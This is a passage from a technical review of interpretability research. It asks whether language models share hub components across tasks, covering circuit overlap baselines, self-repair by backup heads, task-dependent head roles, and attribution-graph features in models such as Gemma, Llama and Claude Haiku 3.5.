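Li and Subramani repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse dictionaries, to check whether only neurons showed high specificity. The average gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. The feature circuits were also about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Removing a task's own feature circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26% to 31%.

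The name task had no gap with either neurons or features. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the name prompts left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead removed the top features for each prompt, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary by prompt.

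Looking for hubs by how reliably components recur can be misleading. The components that recur most reliably may reflect whatever the prompts have in common, including their wording, and the components that produce the answer may hardly recur.

### How much overlap chance produces

The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task in the same model had an average overlap of 0.23.

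An overlap of 0.56 is far above chance by the usual formula, which assumes that every component is equally likely to be in a circuit. That assumption fails for Gemma 2 2B, whose circuits are 93.5% MLP layers although the model has 208 heads and only 26 MLP layers. Li and Subramani matched component types in their ablation controls but not when they measured overlap. The following calculation is not in their paper.

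Suppose that two circuits of 23 components each come entirely from the 26 MLP layers. Chance alone would give them

23 × 23 / 26 ≈ 20.3 shared components

and an overlap of

20.3 / (23 + 23 − 20.3) ≈ 0.79

Two circuits that each consist of 23 of the 26 MLP layers must share at least 20, so their overlap cannot be lower than 0.77. If the circuits were drawn at random from all 234 components, the expected overlap would be 0.05. The circuits in Gemma 2 2B share about 20 components on average, and each has another two to four of its own, so their overlap is roughly 0.77. That overlap shows only that EAP-IG ranks MLP layers above heads in this model, and is not evidence that particular MLP layers form a core.

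Llama-3.2-3B passes a similar test. According to the sizes and proportions that Li and Subramani report, its six circuits contain 28, 21, 20, 19, 16 and 16 of the model's 28 MLP layers. If each task drew its layers at random, the expected number in all six circuits would be

28 × (28/28) × (21/28) × (20/28) × (19/28) × (16/28) × (16/28) ≈ 3.3

The actual number is 14. Each of the six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B contains 29 to 46 of the model's 672 heads, so a head would almost never appear in all six by chance, yet three do. The paper doesn't include this calculation either, but it makes the shared core in Llama-3.2-3B more credible than the high overlap in Gemma 2 2B.

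A claim that tasks share a core therefore needs a stricter baseline than random components from anywhere in the model. The random sets should have the same number of heads and MLP layers as the circuits and come from similar depths, because circuits favor some depths over others. Matching the size of the components' outputs would be better still, since a layer that writes large vectors may get a high EAP-IG score on every task.

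A core should also appear with more than one discovery method, but this one may not. When Li and Subramani kept only the components found in every example's circuit, the overlap between tasks fell from about 0.38 to almost zero under RelP. Under EAP-IG, the overlap persisted in most models.

### Removing the core and the remainder

To find out where the damage comes from, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into components that both tasks use and components that only one uses, counting only those that were in every example's circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition.

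Removing the remaining components exclusive to one task usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. If these components were specialists, removing them should mainly harm their own task. For logic, names and colors, removing them also did little more damage than removing random components. Li and Subramani suspect that these components are either noise from the discovery method or relevant parts that cannot do the task by themselves.

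Removing the components that only addition uses, however, reduced accuracy on addition by 95%, while accuracy on the other tasks fell by 25% on average. The experiment can evidently detect specialized components when they exist. In the two Gemma models, the highest-scoring components for addition are a few MLP layers near the end, whereas those for other tasks are mostly in earlier layers.

The choice of tasks may explain much of this pattern. Li and Subramani made corrupted prompts for the color task and the two science tasks by reordering the answer options, which changes the correct letter but not the facts needed to choose it. The resulting circuits should mainly reflect how the model finds the right letter, so these three tasks are more alike than their subjects suggest. The name task also requires picking an item from the prompt. Only addition and logic require the model to compute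 an answer, and the Gemma models do little better than guessing on logic. A wider range of tasks might produce more exceptions like addition.

### The core in Llama-3.2-3B

The 17 components common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B are 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. Li and Subramani examined where the heads attend from the last token of 16 prompts per task.

Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the special token that marks the beginning of the text and less than 10% on the body of the prompt. This makes it an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere, often to the first token. Head 4.10 therefore looks like a poor candidate for an integrating hub. But the attention measurements cover only the last token, while its circuit score adds up its effects at every position, so it may do something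 more useful earlier in the prompt.

Head 15.18 is more interesting because it puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. In the addition task, 34% of its attention goes to the digits. In the logic task, 47% goes to the words "true" and "false", and in the name task, 47% goes to the names. The head is also in the middle of the model, where a hub would have to be.

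Head 9.21 divides its attention between the first token and the prompt, and in the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads do.

Attention shows where a head reads but not what it copies or which later components use the result. Head 15.18 might pass each task's relevant content to the rest of the model, or it might only mark which words matter. Patching its output between prompts would help distinguish these possibilities. Li and Subramani call their findings preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery and leave the MLP layers, which make up most of the core, to future research.

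### Upkeep or reusable machinery

The shared MLP layers may do general work that every task depends on. Li and Subramani suggest that they store facts, turn tokens into more useful representations or adjust information about position. Or tasks may use the same layer for different things, because a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions.

Overlap between circuits can also be interpreted more positively. Treating it as a failure assumes that different tasks should have different circuits. Training may instead favor operations that serve many purposes, which could be part of why models generalize. In-context learning, for example, probably works because a model can apply the same ways of retrieving and combining information to text it has never seen. If so, the shared core would deserve study in its own right.

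This argument fits the three heads better than the 14 MLP layers. An MLP layer works on one token position at a time, so it cannot retrieve a name from earlier in the text or connect an object with its color unless attention heads have already moved that information to the same position. It could still perform some other reusable operation, but the in-context learning example does not show that it does.

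The neuron-level evidence favors crowding, in which tasks use different neurons in the same MLP layer, over a common operation. The neuron circuits for most pairs of tasks hardly overlap, and only the two science tasks share many neurons. If a shared MLP layer did the same thing for every task, the same neurons should recur across tasks. This evidence is not decisive, because the neurons hardly recur between examples of a single task either.

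In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a correction process that could produce the observed pattern. They measured the cosine similarity between what different layers add to the residual stream, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Over about 100,000 tokens, neighboring layers averaged around −0.2, while layers further apart mostly showed no opposition. Each layer thus partly undoes what the previous one wrote. The effect appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, and came mostly from MLP layers.

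These corrections depend on the text. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. They also found that a correcting layer reverses some directions almost completely and strengthens others. They suggest, but did not test, that one layer adds several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context.

An MLP layer that corrects its predecessor would be useful for almost any task. Its output would change with the prompt, so EAP-IG would score it as important, and replacing its output with the average would hurt performance. Such a layer would therefore pass every test that Li and Subramani applied, even if it did not integrate information from different specialists. General upkeep of this kind is a simpler explanation than integration for most of the core in Llama-3.2-3B, although head 15.18 may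 be an exception.

### Self-repair

Removal can also make a component look less important than it is, because other components may compensate, a behavior known as self-repair. Wang and colleagues saw this when backup heads took over from the mover heads in the name circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that require the model to recall a fact.

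One study measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer also disrupts later layers that depend on its output.

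After an ablation, later layers partly made up for the loss in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, as layer 20 did in one example when layer 18 lost its normal output. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. Around the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of what the ablation had taken away.

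Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks a component by accident, which would favor models that still work without it.

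Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the research to single heads and ordinary text. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes more than making up for the loss.

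Perhaps 30% of the recovery after a head is removed happens without another component taking over. Before the final prediction, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Setting a head's output to zero can exaggerate this amplification. Zeroing one head that Rushing and Nanda examined sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been helping.

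Other apparent repair may come from components that were already opposing the removed ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that ablation merely exposes this opposition, as when the negative mover heads have less to suppress. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As ten retrieval heads were removed one at a time, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression fell almost to zero.

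True backups are easy to overlook when heads are removed one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests two ways of ranking the heads of GPT-2 Small to pick out the eight known backup heads in the name circuit. When heads were ranked by the damage from removing each one alone, a backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, little better than chance. When they were ranked by how much their importance grew after the three mover heads were removed, it did so 94% of the time.

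Because of self-repair, a small ablation effect is weaker evidence that a task doesn't use a shared head, since a backup may have replaced it. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. A head that acted as a backup in many tasks would be a kind of hub, but searches of the intact model would tend to miss it. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the same heads compensate in different contexts. Self-repair is less of a problem for Li and Subramani's results, because they removed dozens of components at once, which left fewer that could compensate.

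### Minimal sets of heads

Another way to deal with backups is to include them in the definition of a circuit. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, look for the smallest set of heads with the following property: after they remove the whole set, putting back any K of its heads restores performance to at least

b + ε (m − b)

Here m is the performance of the full model and b is its performance without the layers that matter most. With the settings K = 10 and ε = 0.25, any ten heads from the set must recover a quarter of the lost performance.

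They applied this to Gemma-9B on three tasks: distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, correct from incorrect sums, and correct from incorrect answers to word problems. They first removed five neighboring layers at a time to find the quarter of the layers that mattered most. Within those layers, they sampled groups of heads and discarded groups that failed to restore enough performance. They ran this search 20 times per task.

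When Chowdhary and colleagues included heads that the search selected less consistently, the overlap between the sets for grammar and sums was about 0.20. With a stricter cut-off, the overlap was about 0.09, slightly below the 0.10 for sums and word problems. The heads that appeared in almost every run, which they call "super-heads", hardly overlapped between tasks. Even sums and word problems, which both require arithmetic, had largely different super-heads.

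The sets varied from run to run, and Chowdhary and colleagues think that several equivalent sets may exist for each task. If so, the search could settle on different heads for two tasks that might have used the same ones. This explanation is less convincing for the super-heads, because they recur. The measure of performance is a more serious limitation, because the researchers trained a separate classifier on at most five dimensions of the model's final activations. This tested whether information about the right answer was present, not whether the model used it to answer.

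The search found no shared super-heads, which is evidence against a core made up of the heads that each task needs most, at least for these three tasks in one model. The result is consistent with the large overlaps that Li and Subramani found, because the search considered only attention heads and the shared core in Llama-3.2-3B is mostly MLP layers.

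## Shared heads whose role changes with the task

A head that belongs to the circuits for two tasks may do something different in each, because its output varies with the text and the effect of that output depends on the later components that use it. Circuit comparisons count the head as shared whether or not its role changes. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain regions that are active in almost every demanding task, since activity alone doesn't show what a region contributes to each one.

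### Flexible hubs in the brain

Shanahan looked for hubs in the brain's fixed wiring. *Multi-task connectivity reveals flexible hubs for adaptive task control* (Cole, Reynolds et al., 2013) proposed that some regions are flexible hubs, which quickly change the regions they work with when the task changes. The main candidate was the fronto-parietal network, a group of regions most active when people do something unfamiliar.

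Cole and colleagues scanned people's brains during 64 tasks built from 12 rules. Each task combined a rule of logic, a rule about the meaning of words and a rule about which finger to use. In one task, people pressed a button with the left index finger if two words, such as "grape" and "apple", had the same answer to the question "Is it sweet?" For every pair of 264 regions, the researchers estimated how closely activity in the two regions rose and fell together during each task. They then gave each region a score for how much its connections varied:

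Vᵢ = (1/263) Σⱼ SD(cᵢⱼ)

Here cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between regions i and j, and SD is its standard deviation over the 64 tasks. The fronto-parietal network had the highest average score, at 0.40 compared with 0.36 for the whole brain. The difference was highly consistent across people but only about a tenth, so flexible hubs differ from other regions in degree. The pattern of connections also identified which task a person was doing, and was consistent between practiced tasks and new combinations of the same rules.

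These connections are correlations, so they may reflect indirect communication. The finding may also depend on the kind of task. *The fronto‐parietal network is not a flexible hub during naturalistic cognition* disputes that the finding extends beyond laboratory tests. Cocuzza, Ito and colleagues (2020) divide flexible hubs into two types in *Flexible Coordinator and Switcher Hubs for Adaptive Task Control*.

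Function-vector heads partly fit the description of a flexible hub, because they send a different signal for each task. Such a hub should also have different effects on the components that receive its signals, which requires a separate test.

### The same facts under two instructions

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) designed such a test in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. Each prompt states whether there is an arrow from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C, where A, B and C are invented names such as Pibepaka and Kupepezi. Depending on the instruction, the model must determine either whether the path from A through B to C is complete or whether there is a direct arrow from A to C. The facts about the arrows are the same under both instructions, and the main comparisons use only prompts where the two questions have opposite answers.

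The study covers five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, Mohapatra and Bassett used two measures to follow four sites at the last token: three attention heads, which they call H1, H2 and H3 in order of depth, and the residual stream a few layers later.

Influence is how far a push on one site moves a later one. Each site has a task direction, roughly the average difference between its activations under the two instructions. The researchers moved a head's output along this direction by δ = 2 standard deviations, first one way and then the other, and calculated

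influence of i on j = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 2δ

where zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the resulting positions of the later site along its own task direction, also in standard deviations. Everything between the two sites stays active, so influence includes indirect routes as well as direct ones.

A site's importance is how much the correct answer's lead shrinks when the researchers fix the site's output at its average. This is the ordinary ablation measure, and it doesn't account for which later components the site affected.

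In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question from the path to the direct arrow raised H1's influence on H3 from 0.011 to 0.024 and lowered its influence on the later residual stream from 0.045 to 0.035. H1's influence on H2 went from −0.015 to almost zero. All of these influences are small, since moving H1 by one standard deviation moved the later sites by less than 0.05 standard deviations.

### How far the pattern turns

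The four sites give six influences and four importance values per task. Mohapatra and Bassett treated each set as a vector, v, and measured the angle between the vectors for the two tasks:

θ = arccos( v₁ · v₂ / (|v₁| |v₂|) )

If all six influences doubled, the angle would be zero. It measures only changes in their relative sizes.

In all four models compared, the influence vector turned further between tasks than the importance vector. The difference was 30.17° in Gemma-2-9B, 14.22° in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.98° in Qwen3-14B and only 0.83° in Falcon-H1-7B. These figures suggest that a component's effect on the answer can look similar in two tasks while its effects on other components change considerably.

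The comparison is less convincing than it looks because the residual stream dominates the importance vector. Fixing the stream at its average erases most of what the model has computed at that position, so the stream accounts for 97.8% to 99.95% of the vector's squared length. When one entry is this dominant in both tasks, the vector's direction barely changes, even if the size of that entry changes a lot. In Gemma, the stream's importance fell from 8.04 logits in the path task to 3.31 in the other task, but the vector turned by only 4.15°.

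Mohapatra and Bassett repeated the comparison with the three heads alone:

| Model | Influence angle, heads only | Importance angle, heads only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.48° | 1.17° |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.91° | 9.42° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.48° | 4.89° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 8.50° | 12.65° |

The order reverses in two of the models, and none of the four differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. In Gemma, the influence angle falls from about 34° to less than 1°, so nearly all of the change in pattern is in how the heads affect the residual stream rather than one another. The study therefore shows that influence changes with the task, but not that it changes more than importance does.

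### Switching the task inside the model

In a second experiment, on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the prompt asks whether the arrow in fact 1 is present or whether the arrow in fact 2 is. Mohapatra and Bassett switched the task without changing the text:

1. They averaged the residual stream over prompts with each question, just under a third of the way through the model, and took the difference.
2. They added this difference while the model processed a prompt that asked about fact 1.
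3. They changed one fact in the prompt at a time and measured how much the outputs of H2 and H3 changed.

They also ran the edit in the opposite direction. Together, the two edits switched both models to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the answers differed. Random edits of the same size didn't switch the answer on any of these prompts.

Before the edit, H2 in Gemma responded mainly to fact 1. The mean squared change in its output was 81.6 when fact 1 changed and 6.5 when fact 2 did. After the edit, these values were 8.4 and 83.5. H3 switched even more completely, and both heads in Qwen switched in much the same way. The six influences also moved most of the way to their normal pattern for the other question, with the squared distance to that pattern falling by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen.

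H2 and H3 may have kept the same role despite this striking change. They could be passing on whichever fact was selected earlier in the model, just as mover heads copy whichever name other heads direct them to. The results for all the heads in the two models make this more likely. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch from one fact to the other, the median head in the last third of the layers after the edit scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. If nearly every late head switches, the fact was probably selected before those heads run, so the switch reveals little about H2 and H3 in particular.

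Neither head was crucial to the new answer either. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored H2 or H3 to its original output and left the edit in place, they undid at most 1.6% of the shift between the two answers.

### The same output with a different effect

A better test for a flexible hub holds the head's output fixed and changes only the context. Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph tasks and asked whether two arrows were both present. The first arrow can affect the answer only when the second is present, since otherwise the answer is no. With the second arrow present and with it absent, they added the same vector to H2's output, one that normally accompanies the appearance of the first arrow. H3's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the second arrow was present as when it was absent.

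The same signal from one head had a larger effect on another head when that signal was relevant. This is the study's best evidence that a component's role depends on the state of the network around it. In Gemma, however, the effect held for only one of the two connections between heads after the researchers subtracted the response to scrambled versions of the signal vector.

They also tried to predict H3's response. For each prompt, they pushed H2 in two ways, recorded the changes aₖ at H2 and bₖ at H3, and combined them into a linear map:

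M = ½ Σₖ bₖ aₖᵀ / |aₖ|²

The researchers built one map with the task edit in place and another without it, this time in the models without fine-tuning. The map that matched the model's current state predicted H3's response to a new change in H2 better than the average of the two maps did. Its error was 53.6% lower in Gemma but only 5.0% lower in Qwen. Even the matching map predicted poorly in Qwen, where its error was about 19% below that of a forecast of no response, compared with 82% in Gemma. The researchers also have to measure new maps for every prompt, so the maps don't yet amount to a general rule for how H2 affects H3.

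These results cover only three heads and one later site per model, on short artificial prompts. The tasks are also similar, since they all use the same three facts. Mohapatra and Bassett chose the heads for their effect on the answers, not because the heads were known to belong to many circuits. Cole and colleagues measured 264 regions across 64 tasks, so they could conclude that one network was more flexible than the rest. Nobody has made that comparison for a language model, so H2 may be no more flexible than any other head in its layer.

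### Functions spread over several heads

Counting hubs by name also assumes that a head is a natural unit. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) tests this assumption in models where the researchers know exactly what the model has to compute.

The models learned from artificial sequences generated by several independent hidden processes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had found that a transformer trained on such data tracks each process in its own orthogonal part of the residual stream. One might expect each process to have its own set of heads as well.

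Training does not require a separate head for each process, because the residual stream sums the heads' outputs. Suppose that tracking one process requires a weight of 0.6 on the previous token. One head could supply all of it, or two heads could supply 0.3 each while also working on something else. In the trained models, some heads specialized in one process, some combined to track a single process, and some contributed to several. The outcome depended on the statistics of the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training.

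The paper introduces a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines where the heads attend with what they write into the part of the residual stream that belongs to one process. This measure recovered the computation that theory predicted, even where individual heads' attention patterns made no sense.

Anyone searching for a connective core could be misled by these models, because a head that contributes to two processes would look like a hub even though the processes have nothing to exchange. The line-break head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is a similar case. Heads can be shared in this way simply because a model has few heads and many things to compute.

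Real language models show signs of the same arrangement. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes several heads in one model that copy from the previous token. They read and write different parts of the residual stream, so together they can carry more information than one head could. One of them gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token and presumably has other functions. *Beyond Components* splits heads and MLP layers into singular directions, separate channels within their weight matrices, and finds independent computations inside a single component on the name task and other standard tests.

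Luger and colleagues explain why a head can perform unrelated functions more easily than a neuron can. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later components can't distinguish its uses without help from other neurons. A head writes in many dimensions, so it can use a different direction for each function.

Luger and colleagues can also check whether a head's uses are related by seeing which features its weights treat as similar. The answer selection head's weights treat features that mark several kinds of relevant content as similar, whereas for the line-break head, the features closest to a feature for a year all concerned years. Applying this check to every head that two circuits share could help separate general operations from coincidences, but so far they have applied it to only a few heads.

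### Heads replaced during training

A role can also persist after the head that performed it stops doing so. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. They used EAP-IG on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, to trace the circuits for four tasks: the name task, Greater-Than, verb agreement and pronoun gender.

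In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a mover head after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that behavior near the end of training, while head 11.0 gained more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same throughout. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance stable, but they did not test this.

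To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they divided the name circuit into three steps and measured the contribution of each:

share of a step = effect of ablating its heads / effect of ablating every component that could act at that point

For the inhibition heads, for example, the numerator is the damage they cause through the mover heads, and the denominator is the damage that all earlier heads cause by the same route. The shares were above 70% for the final step and generally above 50% for the others. They did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles, and they were also high in the larger models. The part of the algorithm that has been described is therefore stable, but the description is incomplete, because a share of 50% means that heads outside the known groups still account for much of the effect.

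A statement such as "head 4.6 is a hub" is therefore true of one checkpoint at most. A model's shared heads could differ between 20 billion and 40 billion training tokens even if its tasks still shared the same operation. Something similar may explain why the most important heads for names and colors overlap much less in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 Medium.

When a mover head shared by several circuits is replaced, the tasks still share a component if one new head takes over in all the circuits at once, but they share only a method if each task gets a different replacement. Tigges and colleagues did not compare circuits between tasks, so their results don't show which of these happens. They also studied only one model family, on easy tasks, and checked the algorithm's stability only for names.

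Lists of hubs may transfer even less well between models trained separately. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares training runs that differ in their random starting weights and finds that heads in the middle layers are the least alike, while the residual stream is comparatively stable. Integrating hubs, which would matter most, would have to be in those middle layers, where heads are hardest to match by name across runs.

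### Shared subspaces instead of shared heads

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for the part of the activations that a task depends on, rather than for heads. He calls this part an algorithmic core. It is a small subspace, or set of directions, at one point in the model and belongs to one task, so it differs from a shared core or a connective core.

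To find it, he records a layer's activations over many prompts in a matrix H, with the average subtracted, and the gradients of the task's output in a matrix J. He then factorizes their product:

H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

The largest values in Σ correspond to directions along which the activations vary a lot and strongly affect the answer. The first few of these directions form the core. The core is sufficient if the model can still do the task when only the part of the activations along these directions remains, and necessary if removing that part brings performance close to chance.

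Schiffman first trained three small transformers, from different random starts, on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each model had a core of 3 dimensions out of 64. The three cores overlapped by 0.02 to 0.04, no more than the average of about 0.05 (3/64) for random subspaces of this size. But once he aligned the cores' coordinates, their contents had a correlation of about 0.99. Models can therefore do the same thing in nearly the same way while using different directions.

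In each of six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the core for verb agreement was a single direction in the later layers. Reversing the activations along this direction in one model raised the probability of "are" after "The key next to the cabinets" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along the direction also correlated between models from different families, at 0.62 to 0.94.

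In the name task, 7 to 21 dimensions at the last token were enough to produce the answer or reverse it, but the models still performed well without them. Schiffman had to remove cores at both the repeated name and the last token, 16 to 143 dimensions in total, to bring performance near chance. He also fitted a linear map from the first core to the second in one model and translated it into another model's coordinates. When he swapped the first core in that other model, the translated map predicted on average 60% of the change in the second core, compared with 77% for that model's own map. The heads involved probably differ from model to model, but the relation between the two sites is similar.

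A subspace can be redundant too. Schiffman trained small transformers to do modular addition and found that during long training, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, while the number he had to remove to make the models fail grew. The models had learned to store the same calculation in many equivalent forms. An ablation that misses some of these forms would make the subspace look unimportant, just as backup heads can hide the importance of a mover head.

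These results and the shared position directions that Tang and colleagues found in CodeLlama-13B suggest looking for hubs among subspaces as well as heads. Schiffman's cores recur across models, but he did not show that they recur across tasks. He extracted cores for agreement and for names from the same six models but did not report whether the two overlap within any model.

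## Hubs in attribution graphs and feature circuits

Features are a finer unit than heads, and a person can usually check what each one responds to. Li and Subramani's removal experiments in Gemma 2 2B suggest that features are also more specialised than whole components. A feature that many tasks share would therefore be more surprising, and more informative, than a shared MLP layer. The main tool for finding such a feature is the attribution graph, which traces how features lead to one prediction on one prompt.

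### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build an attribution graph in five steps:

1. They train a dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. Few features are active at once. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it is about 235 per token out of 30 million.
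2. They swap the MLP layers for the dictionary, which gives a replacement model made of features instead of neurons.
3. For the chosen prompt, they add error nodes to make up the difference between the dictionary's output and the real one. They also freeze the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values in the original run. The replacement then reproduces the model's output exactly on this prompt.
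4. They draw edges from every active feature, input token and error node to the later features and outputs that it affects directly.
5. They prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

Without step 3, the biggest dictionary for an 18-layer model matched the model's next-token prediction on only half of the test prompts.

With attention frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear:

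edge(s → t) = aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the source feature, and wₛₜ is the sum over all routes from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen heads, except routes through other features. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. For example, a "say Austin" feature that gets 4 from "Texas", 2 from "capital" and −1 from something else has a total input of 5. It becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

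Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show what causes the computation they represent. A hub within that computation could also be missing from the graph.

To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If M is the matrix of scaled edges, then

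B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

gives the total strength of all paths between any two nodes. M counts the direct edges, M² the paths of two edges, and so on. Removing the nodes and edges with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by ablating features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The match is worse between features many layers apart, because the two models' responses to a change diverge further from layer to layer.

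*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5. For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from Dallas features through Texas features to features that promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas features therefore carry content, by the same test as moving an attention head's output between prompts about France and Italy. But the researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample.

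### Features shared across languages

In one of these cases, the model has to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It seems to separately represent the operation (finding an antonym), the word to apply it to, and the language of the answer. Features for the operation and the word respond in many languages, while other features track the language and select the right output.

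Lindsey and colleagues swapped each part in turn. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Swapping the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym features had to be set to about four times their normal activation to have this effect, which is stronger than anything the model would produce by itself. Even so, the fact that features from an English prompt work in a Chinese one is good evidence of a shared mechanism.

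The number of shared features depends on whether a feature must be active on every prompt or appear in every pruned graph. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 features active in every language had too little influence on at least one answer to survive pruning.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the features active on paragraphs about many topics with those active on translations of the same paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, where a connective core would have to be, and greater in Claude Haiku 3.5 than in the 18-layer model. Features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. But the comparison shows only which features are active, not whether they influence the output. The antonym prompts vary the language but not the task, so they support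 a common mechanism for antonyms, much as earlier research supported a common circuit for verb agreement in English and Spanish.

### An addition feature in tables and citations

A second case comes closer to reuse across tasks. To calculate 36 + 59, Claude Haiku 3.5 uses one path to estimate the sum and another to compute its last digit, then combines the results. The last digit depends on a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

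Lindsey and colleagues found that much of the ordinary text that activates this "6 + 9" feature has no plus sign. One passage was a table of astronomical observations, where an interval that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. Others were academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960 and volume 36 in 1995, so the model can get the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959. The graph for this citation contains five recognisable features from the simple sum, joined to others that represent when the journal was founded.

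Suppressing the feature changed the predicted year in the citation. Replacing it with a "9 + 9" feature changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

The output of addition features can also feed different paths. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the features for 4 + 5 also feed a path that leads to 27. This account comes from the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues call it only suggestive of a general strategy.

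Of the shared parts described so far, the "6 + 9" feature has the clearest content, but it is closer to a reusable subroutine than to a connective core, which would gather results from many specialised features. It takes in two digits and outputs one, and other features have to recognise that a citation calls for addition and supply the numbers. Researchers found the feature because they happened to inspect its examples, so we can't infer from it how common this kind of reuse is.

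### Degree, PageRank and participation

Network science has several measures that could replace inspection by hand. In-degree is the number of edges into a node, and out-degree is the number of edges out of it. PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes point to it:

PRᵢ = (1 − d)/N + d Σⱼ PRⱼ / outⱼ

The sum covers the nodes j with an edge to node i, outⱼ is the out-degree of j, N is the number of nodes, and d is usually 0.85. A node with no outgoing edges divides its score equally among all nodes. In a weighted graph, each node divides its score in proportion to the weights of its outgoing edges.

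The participation coefficient measures how evenly a node's edges are spread over different groups:

Pᵢ = 1 − Σ_g (kᵢ_g / kᵢ)²

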